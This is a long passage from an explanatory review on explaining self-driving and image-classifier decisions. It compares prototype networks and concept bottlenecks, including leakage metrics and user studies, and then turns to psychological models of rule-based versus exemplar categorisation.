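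Two of the 51 studies gave clinicians both concepts and examples. One used Prototype-based Concept Explanations alongside two purely concept-based methods. The other used concepts, heatmaps and a technique that traces a prediction to influential training examples. In the study with prototypes, clinicians preferred the concept-based approaches to heatmaps for clinical relevance. We can't infer from that preference how concepts compare with examples, or whether both together are better than one alone.

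The results for prototypes alone are mixed. In one study in the review, which used the image classifier ProtoPNet, explanations increased clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. They improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) describes a study by Nicolson and colleagues in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with predictions from a ProtoPNet-based model, and finally with its prototype explanations as well. With the explanations, they felt surer of their estimates, but their trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly. Some performed worse than they had without the explanations.

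These findings seem to conflict with the racing study, in which prototypes made people more alert to failure. The racing participants may have noticed failures more easily because they saw the same few ordinary scenes throughout, and an altered road with a red obstacle visibly matched none of them. ProtoPNet instead explains each prediction by showing similarities between the image and its prototypes, so even a wrong prediction comes with evidence in its favour. If this difference explains the conflict, PW-Net's scene-by-scene similarities could be more persuasive than the racing study's fixed pictures, and more misleading when the agent is wrong.

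*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study of radiologists that suggests the opposite for explanations tied to a particular case. Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared local explanations based on features of the present image with global explanations based on prototypes. Radiologists improved more with the local explanations, in both accuracy and openness to the AI's advice, and were largely unaware of the influence. Because the explanations differed in two ways, radiologists may have benefited from seeing features instead of prototypes, or from seeing something specific to the patient.

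Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave each of 24 people concept, prototype and heatmap explanations of how a model identified a bird. The participants had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning. The concept version was a bar chart of named features such as wings, with a line through any feature absent from the picture. The prototype version showed parts of the bird that resembled parts of training images. For each explanation, participants had to say which parts of the bird were most and least important to the model's identification.

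Sixteen of the 24 people found the plain concept version confusing. Familiar words like "wing" were evidently not enough to make the display clear, and at least some of the confusion came from the crossed-out labels. Six people worked out what the chart meant by changing the bird's features in an interactive version and watching the bars and the prediction change. A dashboard like CW-Net's could cause similar confusion if a driver doesn't know whether 30% beside "intersection" means a distant junction, an uncertain detection or a small influence on the car.

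The researchers compared ways of interacting with the explanations and did not report whether people understood concepts better than prototypes. However, one of their interactive versions partly combined the two. People could move the cursor over a prototype to see the name of the bird part, or over a concept in the chart to see a dot marking that feature in the picture.

Participants found it significantly easier to connect the image with its meaning in this version than in any other, and they preferred it to the plain version. But Panigrahi and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the model. The added names and dots described the bird, so people could read the explanations more easily without learning anything new about why the model had chosen a species.

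## What each kind of explanation can and cannot say

An explanation can be easy to read without answering the reader's question. The safety operator beside the traffic cone might have wanted to know what kind of scene the car was treating this as, why, or what would make it drive on. Scenario types help with some of these questions and prototypes with others.

To compare the kinds of explanation on the same event, suppose that Motional's planner had decided by similarity to prototypes, as PW-Net does. Its prototype for stopping would be a recorded scene in which a van has halted just past a gentle bend, with a fence along the left side of the road. Nobody built this version, so everything below about its display is hypothetical.

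### Five questions about one stop

CW-Net shows the operator directly that the car is treating the scene as "approaching stopped vehicle". The score for this concept peaked shortly before the car stopped, and peaked again after researchers removed the cone. When Kenny and colleagues aligned the two runs in time, the distance between their curves was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. The classifier raised many false alarms about stopped vehicles, but one that recurs so exactly at the same spot is unlikely to be a coincidence.

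The prototype display would show the van scene with a high similarity score. The operator would have to infer from the picture whether the category is stopped vehicles, bends or fenced roads. A caption would add little, because PW-Net's captions name actions and the operator already knows that the car is stopping.

Prototypes do better when the operator asks why the car puts the scene in that category. CW-Net can show that the scene resembles training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. With the van scene on the display, the operator might notice that the empty road also has a bend and a fence. The operator would still be guessing that these explain the resemblance, because a single similarity score covers the fence, the bend and everything else. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, points out the same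 problem with photographs, where a score may reflect colour, shape or both. But a guess can suggest an experiment. The researchers removed the cone because the driver suspected it, and after seeing the van scene they could try covering the fence.

Newer methods try to identify the shared feature. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) uses a theory from psychology in which shared features make two things more similar and features that only one of them has make them less similar. Its networks found such features in handwritten digits, and a driving version might list the bend and the fence as shared and the van as missing. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) takes an existing model, alters concepts in its latent vectors and measures how much the similarity of two images changes.

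An engineer would also ask which training data led to the stop. A scenario type narrows the search to the recordings with that label, but doesn't identify which of them mattered. Kenny and colleagues suggest that CW-Net failed to detect the cyclist because it was trained on too few scenes with cyclists, or because the focal loss did not compensate for their rarity. But adding cyclist scenes alone would not help if the planner's inputs had no suitable features for cyclists.

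The choice of labelled data can also change the explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same image classifier with two labelled datasets (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2022). The main concepts behind "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one dataset, but were a plaything and a road with the other. The researchers also labelled 123 units inside the network with both datasets, and 60 of them received very different names.

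The prototype display would lead the engineer to a single recording, which may have had little to do with how the planner learned to stop. PW-Net's designers pick prototypes for an agent that is already trained, so removing the van scene from the planner's training data might not have changed its behavior.

Suppose the operator instead asks what change would make the car drive on. An engineer with CW-Net can lower the "approaching stopped vehicle" score and see whether the planner picks another trajectory. The operator can only change what is on the road, and the score doesn't show which part of that to change.

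Prototype similarities have a similar limit, though they allow some precise guarantees. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) develops "abductive latent explanations", short lists of similarities that are enough to guarantee a network's output. They rely on how distances constrain each other. For example, suppose the prototypes for stopping and driving on are 2 apart in the same latent space, and the current scene is 0.5 from the stopping prototype. The scene must then be at least 1.5 from the driving prototype. Under PW-Net's formula, its similarity to the stopping prototype is 1.61 and its similarity to the driving prototype is at most 0.37, so with equal weights the car is certain to stop. For the decision to change, the scene would have to be at least 1 from the stopping prototype.

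PW-Net can't use this shortcut because each of its prototypes has its own projection, and distances in separate spaces don't constrain each other. But it has so few prototypes that a display could show every similarity. In either case, "at least 1 away" describes a latent vector, and the operator still wouldn't know whether removing the fence would be enough.

In a situation unlike any before, such as an overturned trailer across the lane, low similarity to every stored scene on the prototype display would be a warning. The warning could fail if the learned projections discarded whatever makes the trailer unusual. CW-Net has no concept for an overturned trailer. In its eight-concept version, the scores for turning left, turning right and going straight always add up to 100%, so at least one of them looks fairly likely in any scene. The yes-or-no concepts could all have low scores, but an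 operator would see the same thing if the classifier had missed something familiar, as it did with the cyclist.

Kenny and colleagues also describe a phantom-braking event that they left out of their main results. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was active again, but on further analysis they found that the car had braked because the trajectory generator failed. If every trajectory the generator proposes involves braking, the car will brake whatever the concept scores are. A prototype wrapper in the same position would not reveal this kind of failure either.

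The online study included this event, and there, too, people who saw the explanation agreed significantly less with the driver's first belief. The explanation that changed their minds named the wrong cause, which is a reason to treat the study's other results more as evidence that people accept CW-Net's explanations than that the explanations are right. However, the researchers say that the explanation ultimately led them to the fault in the generator.

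### Similar to the network, similar to a person

The van scene would help the operator only if the network matched it to the road for the same reasons the operator would. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether this holds for ProtoPNet, an image classifier they trained to recognise 200 bird species.

In one experiment, the researchers took photographs that the network classified correctly and added noise designed to move the prototype matches elsewhere. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for people to see. Before the change, for instance, the network matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. Afterwards, it matched that prototype to the bird's stomach, though it still named the right species. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it moved the match for any of the five most similar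 prototypes. Attacks succeeded on 99.5% of 200 photographs with one version of the network and on 93% with another.

In their other experiment, which involved no attacker, the researchers saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leave faint marks in an image. Three networks classified 80% to 82% of the test photographs correctly when these were compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% of the uncompressed originals. The networks had been using the compression marks to tell species apart, while their explanations pointed to parts of birds. A driving agent could make the same mistake if most of its recordings of stopped vehicles came from one camera with slightly blurred images. The blur would count towards the similarity, but an operator looking at the stored picture would see only a van.

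Repairing a network lowers its accuracy less when the engineer already suspects the cause of the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues protected the networks against crafted noise by training them on noisy images. This cut the attack's success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% in one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% in the other. Compressing a random half of the training images, which addresses a known artefact, changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than two percentage points and made the similarity scores more stable, though not completely.

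Mismatches also occur in ordinary images. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked people to judge the prototypes of six classifiers of birds, cars and animals. In one task, people judged whether a prototype was understandable on its own. In another, covering 1,984 comparisons, they judged whether the prototype showed the same thing as the part of a new image that the network had matched to it.

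| Classifier | Prototype acceptable on its own | Match judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% |

A prototype that is clear on its own can evidently be a poor match for the new image. The percentages for matches may be somewhat too low, because participants saw two matches at a time and may have passed over a fairly good one when the other was better. A smaller study with 15 people, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), found a similar gap. Participants could guess the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, but rated only 27% of the prototypes as fully useful for identifying the class.

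For agents, a visual mismatch isn't always a fault, because an agent may take the same action in states that look different. A car should brake for both a red light and a fallen tree. *ProtoX* therefore uses two kinds of similarity, one based on how states look and the other on whether they belong to the same scenario. PW-Net's projections also group situations by action, so an operator could read a strange match as "the car brakes here too". But that reading would do little to explain why the car responds to this scene as it does, which is what prototypes were supposed to explain.

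Newer encoders have not removed the problem. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) put ProtoPNet on top of a modern vision network and examined two bird photographs. ProtoPNet's strongest matches were mostly in the background, while the paper's own method matched heads, wings, tails and legs. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) retrieves prototypes that are closer to the input image than those of earlier systems, with an average improvement of 17% over the best of them on five datasets. The researchers measured closeness with formulas that approximate human perception because they considered a study with human judges infeasible. The result suggests that the prototypes look more like the input, but it doesn't show that the network uses the features a viewer would notice.

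Other repairs use human feedback. Netzorg, Li and Yu (2023), in *Improving Prototypical Part Networks with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, collected about 500 ratings of prototypes on a five-point scale. They trained a model to predict the ratings, then used it to adjust weak prototypes and replace the worst ones. In 90.1% of test cases, the model ranked a pair of prototypes the same way people had. However, the raters scored how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird, so a match between a head and a stomach could still receive the top rating. The method greatly reduced the use of backgrounds but only slightly reduced the number of prototypes that matched different body parts in different images. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits such inconsistent prototypes according to a user's feedback.

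### When a score carries more than its name

Scenario types have a different weakness, leakage. Suppose a planner has to copy an original planner that stops at red lights, but its only concept is "near a traffic light", which doesn't include the light's colour. In this invented example, 50 of 200 recorded scenes have a red light, 50 have a green light and 100 have no light.

| Scene | True label | Concept score | Original planner |
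|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1 | 0.9 | Stops |
| Green light | 1 | 0.7 | Drives on |
| No light | 0 | 0.1 | Drives on |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier is right in all 200 scenes. The reward layer can also copy the original planner perfectly by stopping whenever the score is above 0.8. This is possible because of leakage, since the scores contain information about red and green that the true labels do not. With the true labels alone, the reward layer's best rule would be right in only 150 scenes.

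Leakage can also make a correction dangerous. If an operator sees a score of 0.7 beside a green light and raises it to its true value of 1, the car stops at the green light.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this kind of leakage by comparing what the score and the true label reveal about the decision:

CTL = max(0, *I*(score, decision) / *H*(decision) − *I*(label, decision) / *H*(decision))

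Here *H* is the uncertainty about the decision, and *I* is how much knowing the score or the label reduces it. CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. In the example, the label removes 38% of the uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. Parisini and colleagues have a second measure for leakage between concepts, which would occur if the traffic-light score also revealed whether a pedestrian was present.

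Ordinary accuracy figures may not show leakage at all. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of networks with nearly the same accuracy, and replaced every concept score with its true value. They compared the result with that of a final layer trained on true values from the start. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the network with little leakage and the second for the one with more.

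| Test dataset | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (tables of numbers) | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0 / 30 points |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0 / 14 points |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 / 67 points |

On 3dshapes, both networks recognised every concept and solved the task perfectly, yet one failed most of the time when given the correct concepts, because its final layer had learned to depend on small differences between scores.

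Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: too little weight on the concept labels in training, scores that can express more than the labels, an incomplete set of concepts for the task, and a final layer that is too simple. CW-Net's reward layer is a multi-layer network, so the last cause probably matters least here. Its concepts are clearly incomplete, and its scores are graded while its labels are not. The preprint's notation also suggests that the reward layer receives logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. If so, the display hides even more, because probabilities of 99% and 99.9% look nearly the same to an operator but have logits of about 4.6 and 6.9. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, networks that used logits leaked more than those that used probabilities.

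A simple remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way of limiting information. In the traffic-light example, rounding would stop the leakage, but the car could no longer tell red from green. Adding a concept for the light's colour would solve both problems, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing.

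*Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that a bottleneck's labels may matter little if it has enough concepts. The paper proves that even random concepts can preserve a classifier's accuracy once their number is roughly proportional to the length of the latent vector. CW-Net has only eight or ten concepts, probably far fewer than its latent vector has entries, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But CW-Net's scores can be trained to be useful for copying the planner, so it should need fewer of them than if they were random. As a remedy, the paper arranges the concepts in a tree of smaller decisions, each of which can use only a few concepts.

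Another remedy takes the concepts from the trained model itself. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes a method by Antonio De Santis and colleagues that extracts features from an image classifier, has a language model name them, and limits each prediction to five. The method was more accurate than other concept bottleneck models but less accurate than black-box models, and De Santis's team still lists leakage as a problem for future work.

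Tests in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) show that designs differ widely in how much they rely on their concepts. The paper retrains each network on shuffled concept labels, so that a picture of a cat might carry the concepts of a lorry. A network that relies on its concepts should then do no better than chance. The paper's own design passed this test, but LF-CBM, an established design, leaked a lot of class information because its final layer predicted the class from graded concept scores.

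*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs using CTL. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108, and ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM leaks almost nothing because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low score doesn't show that its explanations are faithful. The version of CW-Net that runs beside the planner could get a low score for the same reason. *CBM-Bench* (2026) therefore sensibly reports leakage alongside other measures, including whether each concept corresponds to just one score.

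Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always bad. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample. The treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, but that isn't one of the system's concepts, so the system may encode that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade could then change the recommendation for no medical reason.

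*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a network without leakage would often be too inaccurate to use. The paper calls leakage benign if the network stays accurate and still improves when people correct its concepts. To encourage this, it proposes training the network to perform well when all its concepts have their true values. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts leakage about the task if designers control it well, but argues that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

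For a self-driving car, Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is a better defence of the planner than of the display. A planner that distinguishes red from green through a hidden difference in scores is safer than one that can't distinguish them. But the operator still sees only "near a traffic light" and can't tell whether the car has detected the colour.

### Does good driving with wrong labels indicate leakage?

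Leakage could explain how CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner even though its concept scores often disagreed with the labels. The version with eight concepts has three options for steering, two for speed and three yes-or-no concepts. These labels allow only 48 combinations, but the planner has to rank 146 trajectories. With true labels alone, many trajectories would tie, yet CW-Net apparently picked the same trajectory as the original planner 94% of the time. The scores must therefore carry finer information than the labels.

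Some of that information may be harmless. A higher score for "turning left" could indicate a sharper turn, which is close to what the name suggests. Parisini and colleagues' measure would count this as leakage because the label only records whether the car is turning left, but the extra information would hardly mislead an operator.

The low precision could also come from a badly placed cut-off. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.9 to every scene with a stopped vehicle and 0.6 to every scene without one. At a cut-off of 0.5, it reports a stopped vehicle in every scene, and most of its reports are wrong. The score still separates the two kinds of scene perfectly, and the reward layer can learn to respond only above 0.75. The display would then mislead an operator who read 60% as the probability of a stopped vehicle, but no information would be leaking.

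Alternatively, the badly detected concepts may rarely matter. Most driving involves following a lane at a suitable speed, and CW-Net detects "slow" fairly well. The original planner also had no suitable inputs for cyclists, so a useless cyclist score did not make CW-Net worse at copying it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found something comparable in image classifiers. Their method explained the class "bathroom" by a toilet, a shower and other objects that were all harder to recognise than the bathroom itself. They concluded that such an explanation is probably incorrect, since the network is unlikely to recognise the room by first recognising the objects.

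Engineers could separate these possibilities with four tests, none of which Kenny and colleagues report in the preprint:

- **True labels.** Replace the scores with true labels and compare the driving with that of a new reward layer trained on true labels. If only CW-Net's reward layer fails, it was relying on leaked information. If both fail, the concepts are incomplete.
- **Rounded scores.** Round the scores to a few levels, such as low, medium and high, and repeat the simulations. If the driving stays the same, fine hidden differences don't matter much.
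- **Shuffled labels.** Retrain CW-Net on shuffled labels. If it still copies the planner 94% of the time, the named meanings contribute little to its driving.
- **Moved cut-offs.** Choose a separate cut-off for each concept on one set of recordings and measure precision on another. A large improvement would point to badly placed cut-offs.

Kenny and colleagues reply that a poorly detected concept is itself informative about the planner. This is most convincing for a classifier trained only to match the labels, because if it can't find cyclists in the latent vectors, the planner probably can't either. In the main version of CW-Net, however, training also adjusts the scores to help copy the planner's choices, so a poor score could mean that the score has come to encode something else. The parallel version is therefore better for finding out what the planner has learned, although its scores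 don't affect the decision.

### What each kind of explanation costs

Prototypes explain an agent with few examples but require expert attention. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* argues that hand-picked prototypes take a lot of effort to acquire and are inconsistent across tasks, which makes explanations harder to reproduce. Selecting them automatically removes most of this effort, but someone still has to check that the selected scenes mean something to a user.

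Scenario types need labels, and some labels take much more effort to produce than others. A program can label a car as "slow" from its recorded speed, using the range of one to two metres per second in CW-Net's ten-concept version. It can also check whether another vehicle is within three metres. Labels for pedestrians or pickup zones need a person, a detailed map or a reliable detector. *LICORICE* (2024), a method for agents that learn with concepts from the start, needs fewer labels because it chooses carefully what to label. It performed about as well with roughly 500 labels as an earlier approach did with more than a million.

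A set of scenario types is also a fixed vocabulary, so adding "near a fence" would take new labels and retraining. Prototype networks can be slow to change too, although adding a picture of a fence looks easier. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, point out that users can easily spot a bad prototype, but removing it requires retraining, which may not solve the problem. Their system finds many equally accurate networks in advance, so a user who rejects a prototype can switch at once to a network without it.

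Finally, people can follow only a limited number of concepts in an explanation. In a study of 125 people by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 71.7% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used eight concepts, but only 56.8% when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32. CW-Net's eight or ten concepts are well within that limit, but a safety operator who has to watch the road may manage fewer than participants looking at still images.

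A prototype network can base a decision on more prototypes than a person can take in, even if it displays only a few. Many image classifiers display only the ten most similar prototypes, out of as many as 2,000. Davoodi and colleagues checked whether those ten were enough to reproduce the network's decision. They usually were for ProtoPNet, but for ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, only 12% of decisions stayed the same with ten prototypes and 39% with 100. Ten prototypes therefore usually give a ProtoPool user an incomplete explanation. PW-Net and Shared-PW-Net avoid this problem in Car Racing because they have few enough prototypes to display them all.

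Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared how well people could predict an image classifier's output from each kind of explanation. People were right 64.8% of the time with eight concepts and 60.0% with examples. Individual scores varied by 24 to 30 percentage points around these averages, and the researchers concluded that concepts offered little or no advantage.

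## How people combine rules and remembered cases

Kenny and colleagues support their proposal to combine prototypes and scenario types by appealing to how people reason, and they cite two psychology studies. Smith and Sloman (1994) tested whether people sort things into categories by rules or by similarity. Davis, Love and Preston (2012), in *Learning the Exception to the Rule*, studied how people learn the cases that a rule gets wrong.

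Psychologists contrast exemplars (remembered individual cases) with rules (conditions a person can state, such as "if it has wings, it is a bird").

### A coin or a pizza

Smith and Sloman tried to repeat a 1989 experiment by Lance Rips. Rips asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, halfway in size between a quarter (the US 25-cent coin) and a very small pizza. In one group, 63% said the object was more likely to be a pizza, while 69% of another group said it was more similar to a quarter. Rips concluded that people were not categorising by similarity. They seemed to be using a rule, since quarters come in only one size and pizzas in many.

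This difference between the two questions did not appear in Smith and Sloman's first experiment. They suspected this was because Rips had asked participants to think aloud as they chose, and their own experiment had not. In their second experiment, participants did think aloud. When the description gave only the object's size, 67% put it in the more variable category (here, the pizza), but only 50% judged it more similar to that category. When the description added a typical feature of the other category, such as the coin's silver colour, the difference disappeared, with 77% categorising the object as the coin and 74% judging it more similar to the coin.

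These results suggest that people can categorise by rule but do so mainly when they have little other information and must put their reasoning into words. The second experiment can be interpreted differently, though. Being silver may be as essential to a quarter as being the right size, in which case people who called the silver disc a coin were also following a rule.

A later experiment avoided this problem by using invented shapes. Students learned two categories defined by the spacing of a shape's legs. The top of the shape was much more noticeable but only typical of its category. When a new shape combined the legs of one category with the top of the other, students categorised it by its legs but judged its similarity by its top. People can therefore use rules to categorise without thinking aloud, at least after training with feedback.

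### Beetles that break the rule

Davis and colleagues asked people to sort eight drawings of beetles into two groups, Hole A and Hole B. Three of the four beetles in each group followed a rule about one feature, such as thick legs for Hole A and thin legs for Hole B. The fourth was an exception that had the other group's feature. The researchers told participants which feature the rule used and encouraged them to memorise the exceptions. Participants then saw each beetle 30 times, with feedback after every answer, while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

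Participants sorted 87% of the rule-following beetles correctly but only 66% of the exceptions. In a surprise memory test afterward, they had to pick which of two beetles they had seen. They were right 75% of the time for exceptions but only 45% for rule-following beetles, which is no better than guessing. Although they had looked at each rule-following beetle 30 times, they apparently remembered little about it beyond the feature that mattered for sorting.

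A computer model called SUSTAIN predicts this pattern. It starts with one cluster per category, the average of the category's members, and adds a new cluster when an item does not fit. An ordinary beetle matches the average only moderately, while an exception matches its own cluster exactly. Activity in the hippocampus and neighbouring memory regions followed SUSTAIN's predictions of how strongly people would recognise each beetle and how surprising they would find the feedback. ALCOVE, a standard model that stores every item separately, predicted the surprise but not the difference in recognition.

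Davis and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations can't prove that a brain region carries out the process in the model. They also note that an exemplar model can make almost the same predictions as SUSTAIN if each stored item has its own attention weight. Because they told participants about the rule, their study shows how people store exceptions to a rule they already have, but not whether people would look for a rule without being told about one.

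### A rule with stored exceptions

RULEX, a model that Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley published in 1994, describes how a learner might find both the rule and the exceptions without being told. They tested it on objects with four features, each of which has the value 1 or 2. Category A contains 1112, 1212, 1211, 1121 and 2111. Category B contains 1122, 2112, 2221 and 2222. A learner might proceed as follows:

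1. Try a rule based on one feature, such as "1 in the first place means A, and 2 means B". This rule is right for seven of the nine objects.
2. Notice the two failures, 2111 and 1122.
3. Store enough of each failure to recognise it. For 2111, the learner might remember that an object with 2 in the first place and 1 in the last two belongs to A, whatever its second feature.
4. Check a new object against the stored exceptions, and apply the rule if none of them matches.

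Suppose the new object is 2211. The rule puts it in B, but it matches the stored part of the first exception, so the learner answers A. Another learner who had memorised 2111 as a whole would find no match and answer B.

In RULEX, chance affects which rule a learner tries and how much of each exception they store, so the model predicts that people will differ. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley tested this with 227 people, who learned the nine objects and then classified seven new ones. Two of the 128 possible patterns of answers accounted for 27% of the participants. One results from a rule about the first feature and the other from a rule about the third, in each case with the exceptions memorised whole. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) later extended RULEX to features that vary by degrees, such as size.

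### A rule and exemplars joined by a gate

RULEX uses a remembered case only when a new object matches it. In an exemplar model, every remembered case has some influence, which shrinks with distance. The most widely used version calculates the similarity between a new item *i* and a remembered item *j* as

*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*c* × *d*ᵢⱼ), with *d*ᵢⱼ = *w*₁|*x*ᵢ₁ − *x*ⱼ₁| + *w*₂|*x*ᵢ₂ − *x*ⱼ₂| + …

Here *x*ᵢ₁ is the new item's value on the first feature, and *w*₁ is the attention the person gives to that feature. The attention weights add up to 1. The sensitivity *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The model adds up the similarities for each category, and the probability of choosing a category is its share of the total. Raising each sum to a power *γ* before calculating the shares can make the choice more decisive.

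For example, suppose a learner driver knows the rule "if the vehicle ahead has stopped, stop" and remembers four scenes, one of which breaks the rule. The driver now sees a stopped van blocking 0.3 of the lane. The numbers are invented, with *c* = 6, *γ* = 1, and movement coded as 0 for stopped and 1 for moving.

| Remembered scene | Vehicle ahead | Share of lane blocked | Right action | Similarity with equal attention | Similarity with attention only to movement |
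|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue at a red light | Stopped | 1.0 | Stop | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Broken-down lorry | Stopped | 0.9 | Stop | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Car in flowing traffic | Moving | 1.0 | Drive on | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Van parked mostly on the pavement | Stopped | 0.2 | Drive on | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The rule requires the driver to stop. But with equal attention to both features, the exemplars give a 72% probability of driving on, because the new scene is so similar to the parked-van exemplar.

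ATRIUM, which Erickson and Kruschke presented in 1998, contains both a rule module and an exemplar module. It followed a hybrid network that Kruschke and Erickson (1994) had described in *Learning of rules that have high-frequency exceptions*. The rule module draws a boundary on a single feature, the exemplar module works by similarity, and a gate decides how much weight each of them gets for the item at hand:

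*P* = *g* × *P*(exemplars) + (1 − *g*) × *P*(rule)

Suppose the rule module gives stopping a probability of 95% and the exemplar module gives it 28%. If the gate's weight on the exemplar module, *g*, is 0.8, the combined probability of stopping is 41%, so the driver will probably go on. If *g* is 0.1, the combined probability is 88%. The gate learns from feedback which module does better on which items, and gradually gives more weight to the exemplar module near known exceptions and to the rule module elsewhere.

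Erickson and Kruschke tested their model, ATRIUM, with rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. A simple rule based on one of these features separated two main categories, and two exceptions had categories of their own. They then showed people two new items equally far from the rule's boundary, one of them closer to an exception. A plain exemplar model should put the closer item in the exception's category more often. People put the closer item there 11% of the time and the other item 10% of the time, as if the rule applied equally to both. ATRIUM accounted for 97.7% of the variation in all the answers, compared with 89.9% for the exemplar model.

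### The case for a single system

Some psychologists, including one of RULEX's designers, reply that an exemplar model can produce most of this behaviour without a separate system for rules. In the last column of the table, the learner has the same four memories and no rule, but now attends only to whether the vehicle is moving. All three stopped scenes then match the new one perfectly. Two of the three call for stopping, so the probability of stopping rises to 67%.

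The same approach works for the evidence behind RULEX. The exemplar model had failed to predict the patterns of answers when every learner was given the same attention weights for the features. It accounted for 88% of the variation in those patterns once learners were divided into five groups with different weights.

Defenders of exemplar models found a flaw in the ATRIUM experiment. The screen had shown numbers for the rectangle's height and the line's position, and people may have remembered these as part of each item. When the defenders repeated the experiment without the numbers, people put the item near the exception into the exception's category 34% of the time, compared with 4% for the other item. ATRIUM now accounted for only slightly more of the variation than the exemplar model (98.5% compared with 97.3%), although it has eight adjustable parameters and the exemplar model has three.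 Showing numbers also makes a rule easier to put into words, as thinking aloud may have done in the coin experiment.

Supporters of separate systems disagreed. In *Rule-based extrapolation*, Denton, Kruschke and Erickson (2008) argue that exemplar models still don't explain well how people use rules with exceptions, because people extend the rule even to new items that most resemble a known exception. In *Empirical dissociations between rule-based and similarity-based categorization*, Ashby and Casale cite dissociations, which are cases where something affects one kind of categorisation but not the other.

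Dissociations between tasks suggest separate memory systems but do not prove that they exist. People with amnesia, for instance, were poor at recognising dot patterns they had seen but sorted new patterns into categories almost as well as other people. A single exemplar model reproduced both results with a lower sensitivity *c* for people with amnesia. Blurred memories make it harder to tell old patterns from new ones but matter much less in judging what a pattern broadly resembles.

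The dispute is hard to settle because, as Hahn and Chater (1998) argue, "rule-based" and "similarity-based" each cover theories so varied that either kind can fit a wide range of data. The review *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* finds that the experiments do not support only one side. People tend to use rules when items are easy to confuse and remembered examples when items are distinct.

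Both sides accept that the argument has limits. Defenders of the exemplar model agree that people can follow a rule when someone gives them one, as Davis and colleagues did with the beetles. But that study doesn't establish that there are two systems. SUSTAIN is a single system, and its clusters behave like a rule, an average or an exemplar depending on the task.

### Knowledge of several kinds

Lieto (2019), in *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended*, argues instead that a person stores several kinds of knowledge about the same concept. For "dog", these might be a prototype in the psychologist's sense (a typical dog with four legs and a tail), exemplars of particular dogs, and theory-like knowledge, such as the belief that an animal's parents and insides make it a dog, whatever it looks like.

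Lieto proposes an algorithm, DELTA, that first looks for an exemplar similar enough to the new item and uses it if there is one. Otherwise, it also searches the prototypes and takes the closest match of either kind. If that match is a prototype, the algorithm checks whether the item also fits the theory-like knowledge about the category, which can overrule the prototype.

Exemplars come first because they help people classify unusual cases. A penguin is unlike a typical bird, but anyone who remembers another penguin can classify it at once. The last check is for cases such as a dog disguised as a raccoon. Experiments on people support putting exemplars first, but Lieto presents the idea that theories can overrule prototypes as a hypothesis.

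In *Reinforcement Learning with Analogical Similarity to Guide Schema Induction and Attention*, Foster and Jones (2017) question whether rules and remembered cases are separate. In their model, a learner who finds a useful pattern shared by two situations stores the pattern alongside the situations. Foster and Jones see no psychological difference between the pattern and the situations, which lie on a continuum from specific to abstract.

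### How far the comparison holds

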